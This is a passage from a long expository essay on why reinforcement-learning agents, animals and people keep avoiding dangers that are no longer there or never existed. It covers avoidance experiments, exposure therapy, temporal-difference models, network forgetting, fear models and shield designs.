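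One way to test the reply is to look for a rule that excludes the contrived languages, such as requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen language and an ordinary one. The dogmatic language easily meets this requirement in one direction, since it needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run programs in the ordinary language, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translator's length depends on the ordinary language, the protected policy and ε, so a simple policy such as repeating one action adds little. The rule also needs some ordinary language as its standard, and choosing that language raises the same question.

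The weight on hell can also be far below 99%. The theorem requires near-certainty because it covers any policy that earns even slightly more than ε, and the corridor earns much more. On a scale where −90 is 0 and 10 is 1, its reward of 5 becomes 0.95, so a weight of just over 5% on hell is enough to keep a risk-neutral robot there. This is the threshold in the last row of the table above, and looking further ahead does not raise it. An agent can give hell this much weight without a designer rigging the programming language.

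Deliberate penalties on unfamiliar actions, such as those of Tao and colleagues, can also rule out an action before anything has gone wrong with it. These penalties are not Bayesian beliefs about hell, and an engineer can reduce them.

The objection that the theorem is contrived is therefore convincing against its strongest form, in which an agent keeps following an arbitrary and nearly worthless policy. The objection is much weaker when that policy is reasonably good and the feared loss is permanent. The fear is also sometimes correct, but a robot that has always taken the corridor has no observations that could confirm it.

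Adding exploration reduces the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its beliefs, as one way to explore. But an agent that explores enough to stop avoiding every phantom danger will also run into real ones. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent that eventually performs well on average in any computable environment, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be disastrous.

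## Avoidance and phobia in animals and people, and how far the parallel holds

Researchers can teach an animal to avoid a real danger and then remove the danger without warning, to see whether the animal will check if it is still there. Some animals in such experiments kept avoiding the danger for a very long time after it was gone. Others eventually stopped, unlike the greedy robot in the corridor.

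### Avoidance that outlasts the shock

In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer warned of an electric shock. The experimenters then played the buzzer repeatedly without any shock. This usually leads to extinction, the loss of a learned response when the feared outcome no longer follows the cue, but the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned off the shock device for good (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015, *Avoidance learning*).

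The experimenters also blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, so the dogs had to stay and find out that no shock came. This led to extinction in seven of nine dogs, according to *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015).

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that learned to avoid a shock that no longer existed. At first, a light came on and a shock followed about ten seconds later, and the rodents could not escape. The experimenters then gave them a way into a safe compartment and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents left faster and faster. They kept leaving for many more trials, but the response slowly faded. After 270 trials, they stayed in the first compartment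 past the time when the shock used to come.

The rodents learned to fear a real danger, which became a phantom one when the shocks stopped. A robot would be in the same position if it learned to avoid a bridge that really was rotten and engineers then repaired the bridge without updating the robot.

### What rewards a successful escape

A dog that jumps in time to avoid a shock gets neither a shock nor a treat, so it is hard to say what keeps it jumping. Early researchers treated avoidance as a reflex. Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a signal that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had come before food. However, Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not, whereas flexing the leg cancelled the shock, so the consequence of the response seemed to matter. But as Krypotos and colleagues explain, behaviourists of the time did not accept that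 an event that never happened could cause behaviour.

Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory explained avoidance in two steps. First, the animal learns to fear the signal because a shock follows it. Then the animal gets away from the signal, its fear drops, and the relief rewards the escape. Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product. Therapists concluded from the theory that a patient should stay in a feared situation until the fear subsides, because leaving while still afraid would reward leaving.

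Several findings fit the theory badly. The dogs kept jumping after a procedure that should have removed their fear. Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without any signal, although defenders of the theory reply that the passage of time can serve as a signal. Patients improve about equally whether they end a session with high or low fear.

People can also come to avoid things that have never hurt them. In an experiment by Augustson and Dougher, participants first learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. The researchers then paired one symbol with a shock and gave participants a button that prevented it. Participants also pressed the button for other symbols from the same group, which had never been paired with a shock.

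Newer theories, including one by Lovibond, explain avoidance mainly by the animal's expectations. In these theories, the animal learns to expect a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. Once it has learned this, it doesn't need fear to keep jumping. Each jump confirms the prediction about jumping and leaves the prediction about staying untested, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

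### The temporal-difference model

Reinforcement learning offers an account of relief that requires no feeling of fear. Moutoussis and colleagues divide a trial into states that follow one another in time. State 1 begins when the light comes on, each later state begins about two seconds after the last, and the shock comes in State 6. From the earlier states, the animal can jump to safety at a small cost. It learns from the temporal-difference error,

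δ = reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

and moves the value of the current state by η × δ. This is the update rule for longer tasks, here without a discount for delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a shock counts as −10, a jump costs 1, safety is worth 0 and η is 0.1.

1. Fear spreads backwards. While the animal cannot escape, State 6 falls towards −10. State 5 leads to State 6, so it falls too, and eventually so does State 1.
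2. Relief acts as a reward. On the first jump from State 1, the error is −1 + 0 − (−10) = +9. Nothing pleasant has happened, but the outcome is 9 better than predicted, so the animal becomes more likely to jump.
3. Fear fades at the start. As jumping becomes routine, State 1 rises to −1, the cost of the jump. The animal now jumps calmly.
4. The later states keep their low values because the animal no longer visits them. If it hesitates, it moves from a state worth −1 to one worth −10. The error of −9 discourages it from hesitating again.
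5. Late jumps start the decay. Now and then the animal is slow and jumps from State 2. The error is again +9, and State 2 rises from −10 to −9.1. After seven late jumps, it stands at about −5.3.
6. The animal waits longer. As State 2 loses its threat, the animal lingers there more often and sometimes reaches State 3, whose value then rises in the same way. Eventually it reaches State 6 and gets no shock. Once the value of staying has risen above −1, the jump is no longer worth its cost.

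The third step explains how a dog can keep jumping without much fear, which two-factor theory could not. The fifth explains why the rodents stopped. An animal can wait two seconds longer and still escape, so a small lapse gives it some evidence at little risk. The robot at the fork cannot test the bridge by crossing part of it, and a greedy robot never lapses. In the model, an animal that always jumped at once would also keep jumping forever. That may be what happened with the dogs, although their shocks were also very strong.

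Moutoussis and colleagues give a more general reason to expect decay. Let p be the animal's belief that a situation is harmless, and q the probability of getting through one visit unhurt if it is in fact dangerous. After an unhurt visit, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

p / (p + q(1 − p))

This is larger than p whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and q is below 1. For example, a robot that gives the bridge a 10% chance of being sound, and expects an unsound bridge to collapse on one crossing in ten, would raise that chance to 11% after one safe crossing. Avoiding the bridge leaves the belief unchanged, so avoidance can slow the loss of a false fear but cannot make the fear grow.

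Anxiety disorders do grow, however, and do not seem to fade as the rodents' avoidance did. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people treat harmless events as near misses. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that a win is close. Likewise, someone who fears ridicule may notice their own anxiety during an uneventful visit to a coffee shop and conclude that something terrible almost happened, so that the safe visit strengthens the fear. A robot would make the same mistake if it recorded every creak of the bridge as a partial collapse. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and Moutoussis and colleagues propose experiments with near-miss losses to test it.

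### People who can prevent the shock

An experiment by Lovibond and colleagues showed that people can feel safe without believing that a cue is safe. As Vervliet and Indekeu summarise it, people who had learned an avoidance response became fearful again when the experimenters prevented it. The avoidance response keeps people from getting evidence against their belief about the cue, an effect psychologists call protection from extinction. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, also cite human laboratory work in which extinction training was less effective when people could avoid during it.

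Vervliet and Indekeu ran two experiments with 20 people each. Participants saw a picture of an office with a desk lamp. An uncomfortable shock followed when the lamp turned blue, but not when it turned yellow. After two shocks, a red button appeared with the lamp, and clicking it cancelled the shock. Participants had eight blue trials with the button. The researchers then removed both the button and the shocks for eight or twelve blue trials, brought the button back for four, and removed it again for the last four.

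Participants rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous while they had the button. When the button disappeared, their ratings jumped back to about where they had been after the original shocks. They had learned that clicking worked, but nothing new about the lamp. The ratings fell again over the unprotected trials, though not completely. When the button returned, participants resumed clicking, but less often than before. When it disappeared a second time, they rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had at the end of the unprotected trials, although they had received no shocks in between.

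In the second experiment the button stayed on the screen, and the researchers told participants not to click it. The results were similar to those of the first experiment, but clicking declined more. The late rise in threat ratings was clear after eight unprotected trials but not after twelve. Longer exposure may therefore prevent this rise, but each group had only about ten people.

The return of clicking is weaker evidence of a false belief than the rise in the ratings, because clicking carried no penalty and so made sense even for someone who thought a shock very unlikely. However, the difference in skin conductance (a measure of arousal based on sweating) between the two lamps did not show a matching rise. Neither experiment had a group without the unprotected trials, so it is unclear how much those trials reduced the clicking.

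### Exposure therapy as forced exploration

In exposure with response prevention, a patient gradually enters a feared situation and refrains from the usual protective actions. It is the first-line treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in adults in England. In reinforcement learning terms, it is forced exploration, because the therapist gets the patient to take an action that the patient would avoid based on their own estimates.

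Exposure brings the patient into the avoided state, and response prevention lets the patient learn whether that state is dangerous. A patient who touches a door handle, washes at once and stays healthy can attribute this to the washing. Similarly, a robot that crossed the bridge while a crane carried its weight would not learn whether the bridge holds.

Moutoussis and colleagues simulated the treatment by making the jump unavailable, so that the agent had to pass through all six states without a shock. The treatment only had to raise the values far enough for the agent to visit the later states by choice, after which ordinary experience removed the remaining fear. The greedy robot would recover in a similar way if somebody closed the corridor for the 11 trips it needs. It would then keep crossing by choice and correct the remaining error.

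Some therapists use less direct methods. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there dressed very well and would mock her clothes. She stood out of sight near one for an hour and noted what people wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in.

Fear often comes back after successful treatment. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, explain that the original fear memory survives extinction. The person learns that the cue can also be safe, and this second memory suppresses the first. Fear can return in a new place, after a long time, or after an unexpected bad event. A patient who has learned to speak calmly in front of a therapist may be afraid again at work. Practising in several settings reduces this problem.

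López-Moraga and colleagues cite a sample of 2,606 patients in which three out of ten completed fewer than eight sessions of prolonged exposure. Clinicians attributed 45% of the dropouts to distress or avoidance. This is one argument for letting patients keep some safety behaviours, at least early on. These behaviours can make people more willing to undergo treatment, and some studies have found no harm to its outcome. Patients may learn less when they face a feared situation with a safety behaviour than without one, but they still learn more than if they refuse to face it.

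### When avoidance does not protect fear

If avoidance preserves fear by blocking evidence, animals that have avoided a danger should learn more slowly that it has gone. López-Moraga and colleagues tested this in three experiments with hungry male rats. A tone signaled a foot shock, which a rat could escape by stepping onto a platform, but from there it could not press the lever that gave it food. Each of these rats had a yoked partner that received the same tones and shocks but could not control them.

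Both groups then heard the tone without shocks, and they lost their fear at similar rates, even when the avoiding rats could still use the platform. Those rats used it significantly less after a single session. In the experiment with four days of extinction, no rat met the researchers' criterion for persistent avoidance, which was spending more than half of the tone on the platform early on the third day. The few differences between the groups mostly favoured the rats that had been able to avoid. For instance, after a reminder shock in one experiment, they kept pressing the lever more than their partners did.

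López-Moraga and colleagues think the lost food explains the result, because a hungry rat has a reason to leave the platform. The robot example supports this. If an ordinary crossing earned a reward of 20 instead of 10, nine crossings and one false collapse would average 9, and the robot would never have moved to the corridor. But the experiments had no group that could avoid without losing food, so they do not isolate the effect of losing food. Stepping onto the platform also did not end the tone, whereas the avoidance response did in many earlier tasks. The rats had only two days of avoidance training, and in other laboratories, where training lasted ten days, about a quarter of rats went on avoiding.

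Longer avoidance training seems to make fear more persistent. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compares rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. Both groups then had four days of tones without shocks, with a barrier blocking the platform. They froze equally often at first, but by the fourth day the rats trained for 20 days froze significantly more.

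People do not always avoid less when avoidance carries a penalty. In *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction*, Labrenz, Kalenbach and colleagues (2025) gave 33 healthy volunteers a choice between accepting an announced dose of visceral pain and trying to avoid it. Trying to avoid it sometimes worked and sometimes led to pain at an unpredictable moment. The volunteers chose avoidance on 55% of trials. They chose it again 80% of the time after it had just worked and 66% of the time after it had just failed. Those who avoided more were more afraid of the warning cue at the end of this phase of the experiment.

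That correlation does not show that avoiding caused the fear. Avoiding brought the volunteers more pain, which is a further reason to be afraid, whereas the rats lost food. The pain was also real during the choices, so the volunteers were not avoiding a phantom danger.

Avoidance can also continue after the false estimate has gone. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, researchers removed the platform and played the tone without shocks until it hardly interrupted the rats' lever-pressing, which took up to five sessions, and then put the platform back. Vervliet and Indekeu report that rats treated this way began using the platform again, although their fear had gone.

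Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, separate three possible causes of needless avoidance: an exaggerated estimate of the threat, a habit that no longer depends on its outcome, and a general tendency to avoid. They cite a study in which patients with OCD avoided more than healthy people, but only after many avoidance trials, and the two groups did not differ in skin conductance. These results suggest that the extra avoidance was a habit. Such a habit is not a phantom danger, because the person may know that the situation is safe. More evidence of safety would then do little to change the behaviour.

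### Mice and a harmless object

Animals also avoid things that have never harmed them. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) analysed recordings of 26 mice that encountered a new, harmless object in a familiar arena. A cautious mouse faces the object and keeps its tail behind its body, while a confident one lets its tail come close to the object. All the mice were cautious at first. Twelve became confident and later lost interest, five became confident and stayed interested, and nine never became confident.

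In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse weighs the appeal of exploring against the chance that a predator will notice it. The mouse believes that this chance grows with the length of the visit:

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

Here h(τ) is the believed chance that a predator has appeared by step τ, and each θ is the added risk of one more step. There is no predator, so every visit lowers the estimates for the steps it includes, but short visits give only limited evidence about longer ones. Suppose a mouse starts with 0.3 for each of θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄, which puts the risk of a four-step visit at 66%. If it makes only two-step visits, it can learn that θ₂ is 0, but it will still put the risk of a four-step visit at 51%, because its estimates of θ₃ and θ₄ have not changed.

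The mouse's interest in the object also declines as it explores without finding a reward, and recovers slowly while it stays away. Timid mice start with a firm belief in the danger, and their interest runs out before they have gathered enough evidence to change it. Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring". In the model, even these mice would eventually become confident because their interest keeps recovering and bringing them back, but this could take a very long time. Forcing them to stay near the object would speed it up. The recordings ended too early to test whether timid mice do eventually become confident.

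The model also gives each mouse a CVaR objective, and the timid mice generally fit a lower α. But Shen and Dayan could not distinguish strong risk aversion from a pessimistic initial belief. A model without risk aversion fitted the behaviour equally well if each mouse had its own beliefs about the predator, whereas differences in α alone could not account for all the mice. Timid behaviour is therefore compatible with a CVaR objective, but the study does not show that mice have one.

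There is similar evidence for people. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) applied a CVaR model to human choices in a well-known two-step decision task. It found substantial risk aversion, which earlier analyses had missed because people also tend to repeat their choices.

### Where animals and artificial agents match and differ

The parallel is closest in the learning rule. Neither the temporal-difference model of the animals nor the robot updates the value of an avoided state, and forced visits correct that value in both.

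False fears in people and animals have partly the same sources as those in agents. Carpenter and colleagues cite research in which only 18% to 57.5% of people with a specific phobia could recall an event that had caused it. Many of the others may have learned their fear from what they saw or heard. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) compares the inborn fear of new things with the pessimistic starting values that engineers give some agents. Both can protect a beginner but become harmful when the environment turns out to be safer than expected.

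Animals explore more than a greedy agent. They are sometimes slow to escape, they can approach a danger gradually, and their curiosity recovers. They can also be more cautious than artificial agents that lack a safety objective. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), standard agents took about 7 steps on average to finish a navigation task, while mice took about 14. One standard agent never paused in 1,000 runs. A modified agent took about as many steps as the mice. The comparison suggests that an ordinary agent may need a designer's penalty, a risk-averse objective or a bad record to avoid danger as strongly as a timid mouse does.

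Fear and reward may also be more separate in animals. Mahajan and Seymour describe proposals that the brain has one system for seeking reward and another for learning about punishment, so that later rewards cannot overwrite the memory of a danger. A cost critic separates the two in much the same way. After successful treatment, a fear can also return in a new place. The robot has no counterpart to this because it keeps a single average, but an agent with several memories or controllers could have one.

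Habit has a closer counterpart in agents that store their policy separately from their value estimates, because they can go on avoiding for a while after the estimates have improved. A designer can check for this by reading both the policy and the estimates. Shen and Dayan could not separate a mouse's beliefs from its attitude to risk, because researchers have to infer both from the same behaviour. The designer of an artificial agent can keep the learned estimates, set α to 1 and see whether the agent still avoids the bridge.

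## What neural-network agents do with feared states

The robot keeps its estimates in a table, so the entry for the bridge stays fixed while the robot takes the corridor. Agents that face too many states for a table use a neural network, whose parameters are shared across states, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others. An overestimate of danger can therefore shrink or grow while the agent avoids the state.

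### How the estimate for an avoided state drifts

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this side effect churn and derive its approximate size:

change in the unvisited estimate ≈ η × similarity × error at the visited action

The error is the difference between the result and the prediction. The similarity is the inner product of the two estimates' gradients. It measures how much the estimates depend on the same parameters, and it can be positive or negative. It is zero for two entries in a table.

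Suppose the robot uses a network in which the corridor has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the bridge. As long as the corridor yields the expected reward of 5, the error is zero and the bridge's estimate stays at the false value of 0, just as in a table. If the corridor floods and its reward drops to −1, the first error is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the corridor's estimate falls from 5 to 4.4 and the bridge's from 0 to −0.3. By the time the corridor's estimate has settled at −1, the bridge's has fallen to −3.

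A robot with a table would cross the bridge as soon as its estimate for the corridor fell below 0. The robot with the network stays in the flooded corridor because lowering its estimate for the corridor also lowered its estimate for the bridge. If the similarity were −0.5, the same flood would raise its estimate for the bridge, and it would cross even sooner than a robot with a table.

Real networks are rarely free of errors. Tang and Berseth cite earlier work in which a single ordinary update changed the best-rated action in about 10% of the states in an agent's memory. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports changes of similar size in two very different agents across a range of Atari games. The changes were largest early in training but remained large after performance stabilised.

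Churn can act as unplanned exploration. If it raises the bridge's estimated value above the corridor's even once, the robot crosses and gets new evidence. A shift in the other direction just keeps the robot in the corridor. Given enough time, a network should therefore escape some phantom dangers that a table would preserve. The 10% figure doesn't show how often this happens, because a small shift reverses a choice between two nearly equal actions more easily than a choice between actions valued at 0 and 5.

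### Early penalties on the island

In the island experiment by Mani and colleagues, a network's fear spread to safe places. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every action from an image of the whole grid. It could move left, right, up or down but not stand still. Stepping into the water ended the episode with a heavy penalty, and only the goal gave a reward. The researchers made four versions of the island with different water, start and goal positions, and picked one at random for each episode to keep the agent from memorising one route.

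The agent that rated every cell low and got stuck near its start received only the image. The successful agent also received each cell's distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Both explored widely at first. The stuck agent later moved back and forth between two cells, which was as close as it could come to standing still.

The image already contained the distances, so the first agent had the information it needed to tell safe cells from risky ones but did not learn to use it. A table with a separate entry for each cell has no shared parameters, so it could not have spread the penalties in this way, although low values can still pass from a cell to the cells that lead to it.

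Mani and colleagues attribute the failure to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences on what it learns later. A known remedy is to reset the network from time to time. When they tried this with a DQN, failures during training rose significantly and performance barely improved. A reset erases correct fears along with false ones, so the agent has to fall into the real water again to relearn that it is dangerous.

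They also looked for the bias in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep expected cost within a limit. The task was to turn a pen with a simulated hand that has 24 movable joints. Dropping the pen cost 1 and could happen only once per episode, so the cost limit was in effect the highest acceptable probability of a drop. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also performed worse. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, the agent learned nothing about the task and did not move.

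This result is weaker evidence of a phantom danger than the island result. An untrained hand trying to turn a pen will probably drop it more than once in a hundred attempts, so keeping still may be a correct response to the limit. The researchers attribute the stillness to early penalties, but they do not compare the agent's estimate of the risk with the true risk. The agent could be keeping still because its estimate is false or because the limit is too strict to allow practice.

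### A model of the steps to a cost

On the island, the researchers supplied the distances themselves. For other tasks, they trained a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to learn similar information from the agent's own experience. It works as follows:

1. At the end of each episode, the method labels every state with the number of actions that remained before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the agent reached none, the label is a fixed maximum, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task.
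2. The model learns to predict these labels. For each state, it gives a probability distribution over the number of steps to danger, in groups of four steps.
3. The agent receives this distribution as an additional input when it chooses an action.

The model only helps the agent distinguish states where accidents usually follow within a few steps from states where they do not. It does not block any action.

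Mani and colleagues added the model to four existing safety methods and trained each version five times. The table shows the average results without and with the model for the pen task and for a driving simulator that penalizes collisions.

| Base method | Pen: return | Pen: drops in training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
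| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |

Every average improved, although individual runs varied widely. CPO's 47% success rate, for example, had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. In two navigation tasks, all four methods also earned more reward with the model. CPO's return in one of them rose from 6.25 to 11.63. The cost per step fell by only 2% to 7% in both tasks.

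The benefit was larger when danger was harder to recognise in the input. The model raised CPO's return by about 80% with distance readings from a laser sensor, and more than tripled it, from 2.5 to 8.1, with colour images. A simpler model that predicted only the probability of failure under the current policy did not help because, according to Mani and colleagues, CPO's cost critic already contains that information.

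These results show that better information about danger can improve both reward and safety, but they do not measure how many of the original agents' fears were false. The steps-to-cost model learns from the same log as the agent, so if the robot's sensor falsely reports a collapse on one crossing in ten, the model learns that one crossing in ten ends in a collapse. The model cannot correct these false reports, though it can keep the fear of one bridge from spreading to every other bridge.

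The model discards its oldest data when its memory is full, so a false record eventually disappears. The researchers chose this rule to keep the data relevant to the agent's current policy. The model can also miss real dangers, because a state at the start of a long one-way track looks safe if the disaster at the far end lies beyond the maximum number of steps.

### Dangers that networks forget

The island agent feared too much, but a network can also lose a correct fear. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope between positions 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn, and falls off at either end. The reward each turn equals the player's position. The solution is to move left above a certain position and right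 below it.

A DQN quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with further training it switched to always going right and fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of accidents, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

The agent forgets that the edge is dangerous because it succeeds in avoiding it. It gathers no more data about the edge, so the edge makes up a shrinking share of the training examples and eventually almost none. Unlike a table, which would have kept the edge's low value, the network then estimates that value from what it learns elsewhere on the slope, where going right means more reward.

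Most such agents train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences, and Lipton and colleagues note that large penalties stop working once the accidents have left it. A false alarm would also lose its effect once it left the buffer. Suppose the robot's buffer holds its last 1,000 trips, and its estimate for the bridge is always the average bridge reward in the buffer. The nine good crossings came before the false collapse, so they leave first. After trip 1,005, four good crossings and the collapse remain, and the estimate has fallen from 0 to −10. After trip 1,009, only the collapse remains, and the estimate is −90. One trip later, the buffer has no record of the bridge, and the estimate depends entirely on drift.

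Forgetting can rid an agent of a false fear for good, but it also makes the agent repeat real accidents. If the robot forgets that a bridge is rotten, it crosses, the bridge collapses, and the robot learns the fear again. If it forgets a phantom danger, it crosses safely and has no reason to go back to the corridor.

### Whether newer agents still forget

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also proved that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget, which explains why the Bayesian learners in the theory of self-confirming equilibrium can keep a false belief forever while a network may lose it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the loss of skills rather than fears, in simulated cars that learned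 four parking tasks one after another. Cars trained with two of the three learning methods lost their skill at perpendicular parking after the switch to diagonal parking at 500,000 steps. Those trained with the third, SAC, began to lose it only at around 1.25 million steps.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) directly tested whether agents remember a safety rule. A simulated robot arm learned a series of tasks, such as operating a tap and pressing a button, and was not supposed to tip over a nearby coffee mug. This rule stayed the same throughout. An agent trained with CPO suddenly broke it more often when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button task.

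The first increase could simply reflect unfamiliar movements. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already learned to press the button without tipping the mug. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes.

They also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects old knowledge by penalising changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. Their version, Safe EWC, also subtracts the cost from the reward. It avoided the sudden increases, and its average total cost was about 25,000, compared with 69,000 for CPO. However, it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with CPO's 85%. Part of the lower cost may come from inactivity, since an arm that does little has fewer chances to tip a mug.

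The same method had a smaller drawback in a running task with a speed limit, where it had the lowest cost of the eight methods (393, against 496 for CPO) and a slightly higher reward than CPO. A variant that protected mainly the parameters associated with low-cost behaviour, without penalising cost in the reward, did not prevent violations.

These experiments all concern real rules and useful skills. They make it plausible that a network will also forget a phantom danger, but none introduced one and measured how long it lasted. Forgetting can also be too slow to help, since the island agent was still stuck at the end of its training.

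### How a fear model could preserve a false alarm

Lipton and colleagues proposed to stop the forgetting with a separate network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the method stores the preceding states in a danger buffer that keeps them permanently. Other states go into a safe buffer. The model trains on equal numbers of examples from both. The agent then learns from

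reward + estimated value of the next state − λ × fear of the next state

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

The method worked well on the simple tasks. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In three Atari games, agents with the model earned more reward than ordinary DQNs, although in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. Showing an ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help, so predicting danger separately seems to matter.

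The permanent buffer would be harmful after a false alarm. Suppose both buffers keep everything and each trip counts as one record. The danger buffer then holds the false collapse, and the safe buffer holds the nine good crossings and N later trips through the corridor. A model that fits the equal mixture exactly gives the bridge a fear of

1 / (1 + 9 / (9 + N))

The robot's estimated risk of collapse on the bridge is 50% immediately after the collapse, although the log contains only one collapse in ten crossings. The estimate rises to 92% after 91 corridor trips and 99% after 991. It rises even though the robot learns nothing new about the bridge, because the corridor trips make good crossings a shrinking share of the safe examples.

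More good crossings would not solve the problem. Even if the robot never used the corridor again, the fear would stay at 50%, since half the training examples would still show the bridge as deadly. Only other recorded catastrophes could dilute it. With a fear factor above 10, the penalty at 50% exceeds 5, so the robot would prefer the corridor even if it correctly valued the bridge at 10. (This calculation follows from the sampling rule. Lipton and colleagues did not test false alarms.)

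With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, fear provably reduces the agent's reward by at most λ × ε, where ε is the probability that the best policy visits the danger zone. This limit is small for a real cliff, which a good policy rarely approaches. But the robot's best policy is to cross the bridge every day. If the fear model treats the bridge as part of the danger zone, ε is large and the guarantee permits a much larger loss.

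### Designs that keep dangers on purpose

Some designs don't leave the memory of danger to a network's parameters. The simplest remembers the worst result ever observed. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, credits Heger with this rule, in work from 1994. For every state and action, the agent stores

new cost = max(old cost, observed cost)

and chooses the action with the lowest stored cost. A stored cost can rise but never fall, so a mistaken entry is permanent. Even the CVaR robot would recover from one false collapse after enough good crossings, but with this rule no number is enough.

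Ameloot's own method, A-learning, replaces the costs with permanent bans. The agent observes a state as a set of features and starts with every feature-action pair allowed. When an action leads to an aversive signal, the agent deletes that action for all features of the current state. It does the same when an action leads to a state with no allowed actions left, so bans can spread backwards along a route. The agent never explores at random and never gives a banned action a "second chance".

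Ameloot defends this severity with an example in which an action repeatedly gives a reward of 5 for a long stretch, then −10 for an equally long one. An agent that updates a running estimate with a fixed step size keeps switching between rating the action good and bad. A-learning bans it after the first −10. Because the A-learning agent only deletes combinations, and there are finitely many, its rules eventually stop changing. Ameloot proves that if some set of combinations never leads to an aversive signal, the agent keeps all of them. If any action remains for a starting state after the rules have settled, every later attempt from that state avoids aversive signals.

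The proof assumes that the signals are correct. A faulty sensor could make the agent delete a safe combination, and the algorithm would never restore it. The ban would also apply to any other bridge, unless that bridge had at least one feature that the first bridge lacked and that still allowed crossing.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes ShieldPPO, an agent that extends PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a list of forbidden state-action pairs. After a catastrophic action, the agent adds the pair to the list and sets the probability of that action in that state to zero from then on.

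Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent identifies catastrophic actions without error. They suggest removing entries only to save memory, starting with those the agent rarely encounters. This would not help the robot much, because it reaches the fork every morning and would consult the entry for the bridge each time. They also mention a more compact list, the Bloom filter, which never loses a forbidden pair but sometimes treats a safe action as forbidden. It could create phantom dangers without any false reading.

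The safety gains were large in a grid test where hidden lava covered some tiles in about 6% of episodes. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and stepping into lava gave a penalty of 1,000. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method to reach the optimal policy consistently. A risk-averse method that uses CVaR learned to barely move at both settings tested. Ordinary PPO also stopped moving in most runs.

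Shperberg and colleagues suggest that PPO repeated its mistakes and received the huge penalty so often that it learned to avoid moving altogether. ShieldPPO received the penalty only once for each mistake, so it could keep exploring everywhere else. If this is right, a permanent memory of specific dangers can prevent the general fear seen on the island. When ten agents shared one list of dangers, they reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists. In a fleet of robots, however, one false record of a collapse on a shared list would keep every robot off the bridge.

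*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a memory that can change. It starts from the opposite concern, that cost critics underestimate danger. The same concern led Guo and colleagues to combine several critics. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that two existing methods consistently underestimated it.

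The 1,000 episodes followed the agent's current policy, so they tested the critic only on behaviour the agent had chosen. The result is therefore consistent with the island experiment, where the false alarms were in cells the agent no longer visited.

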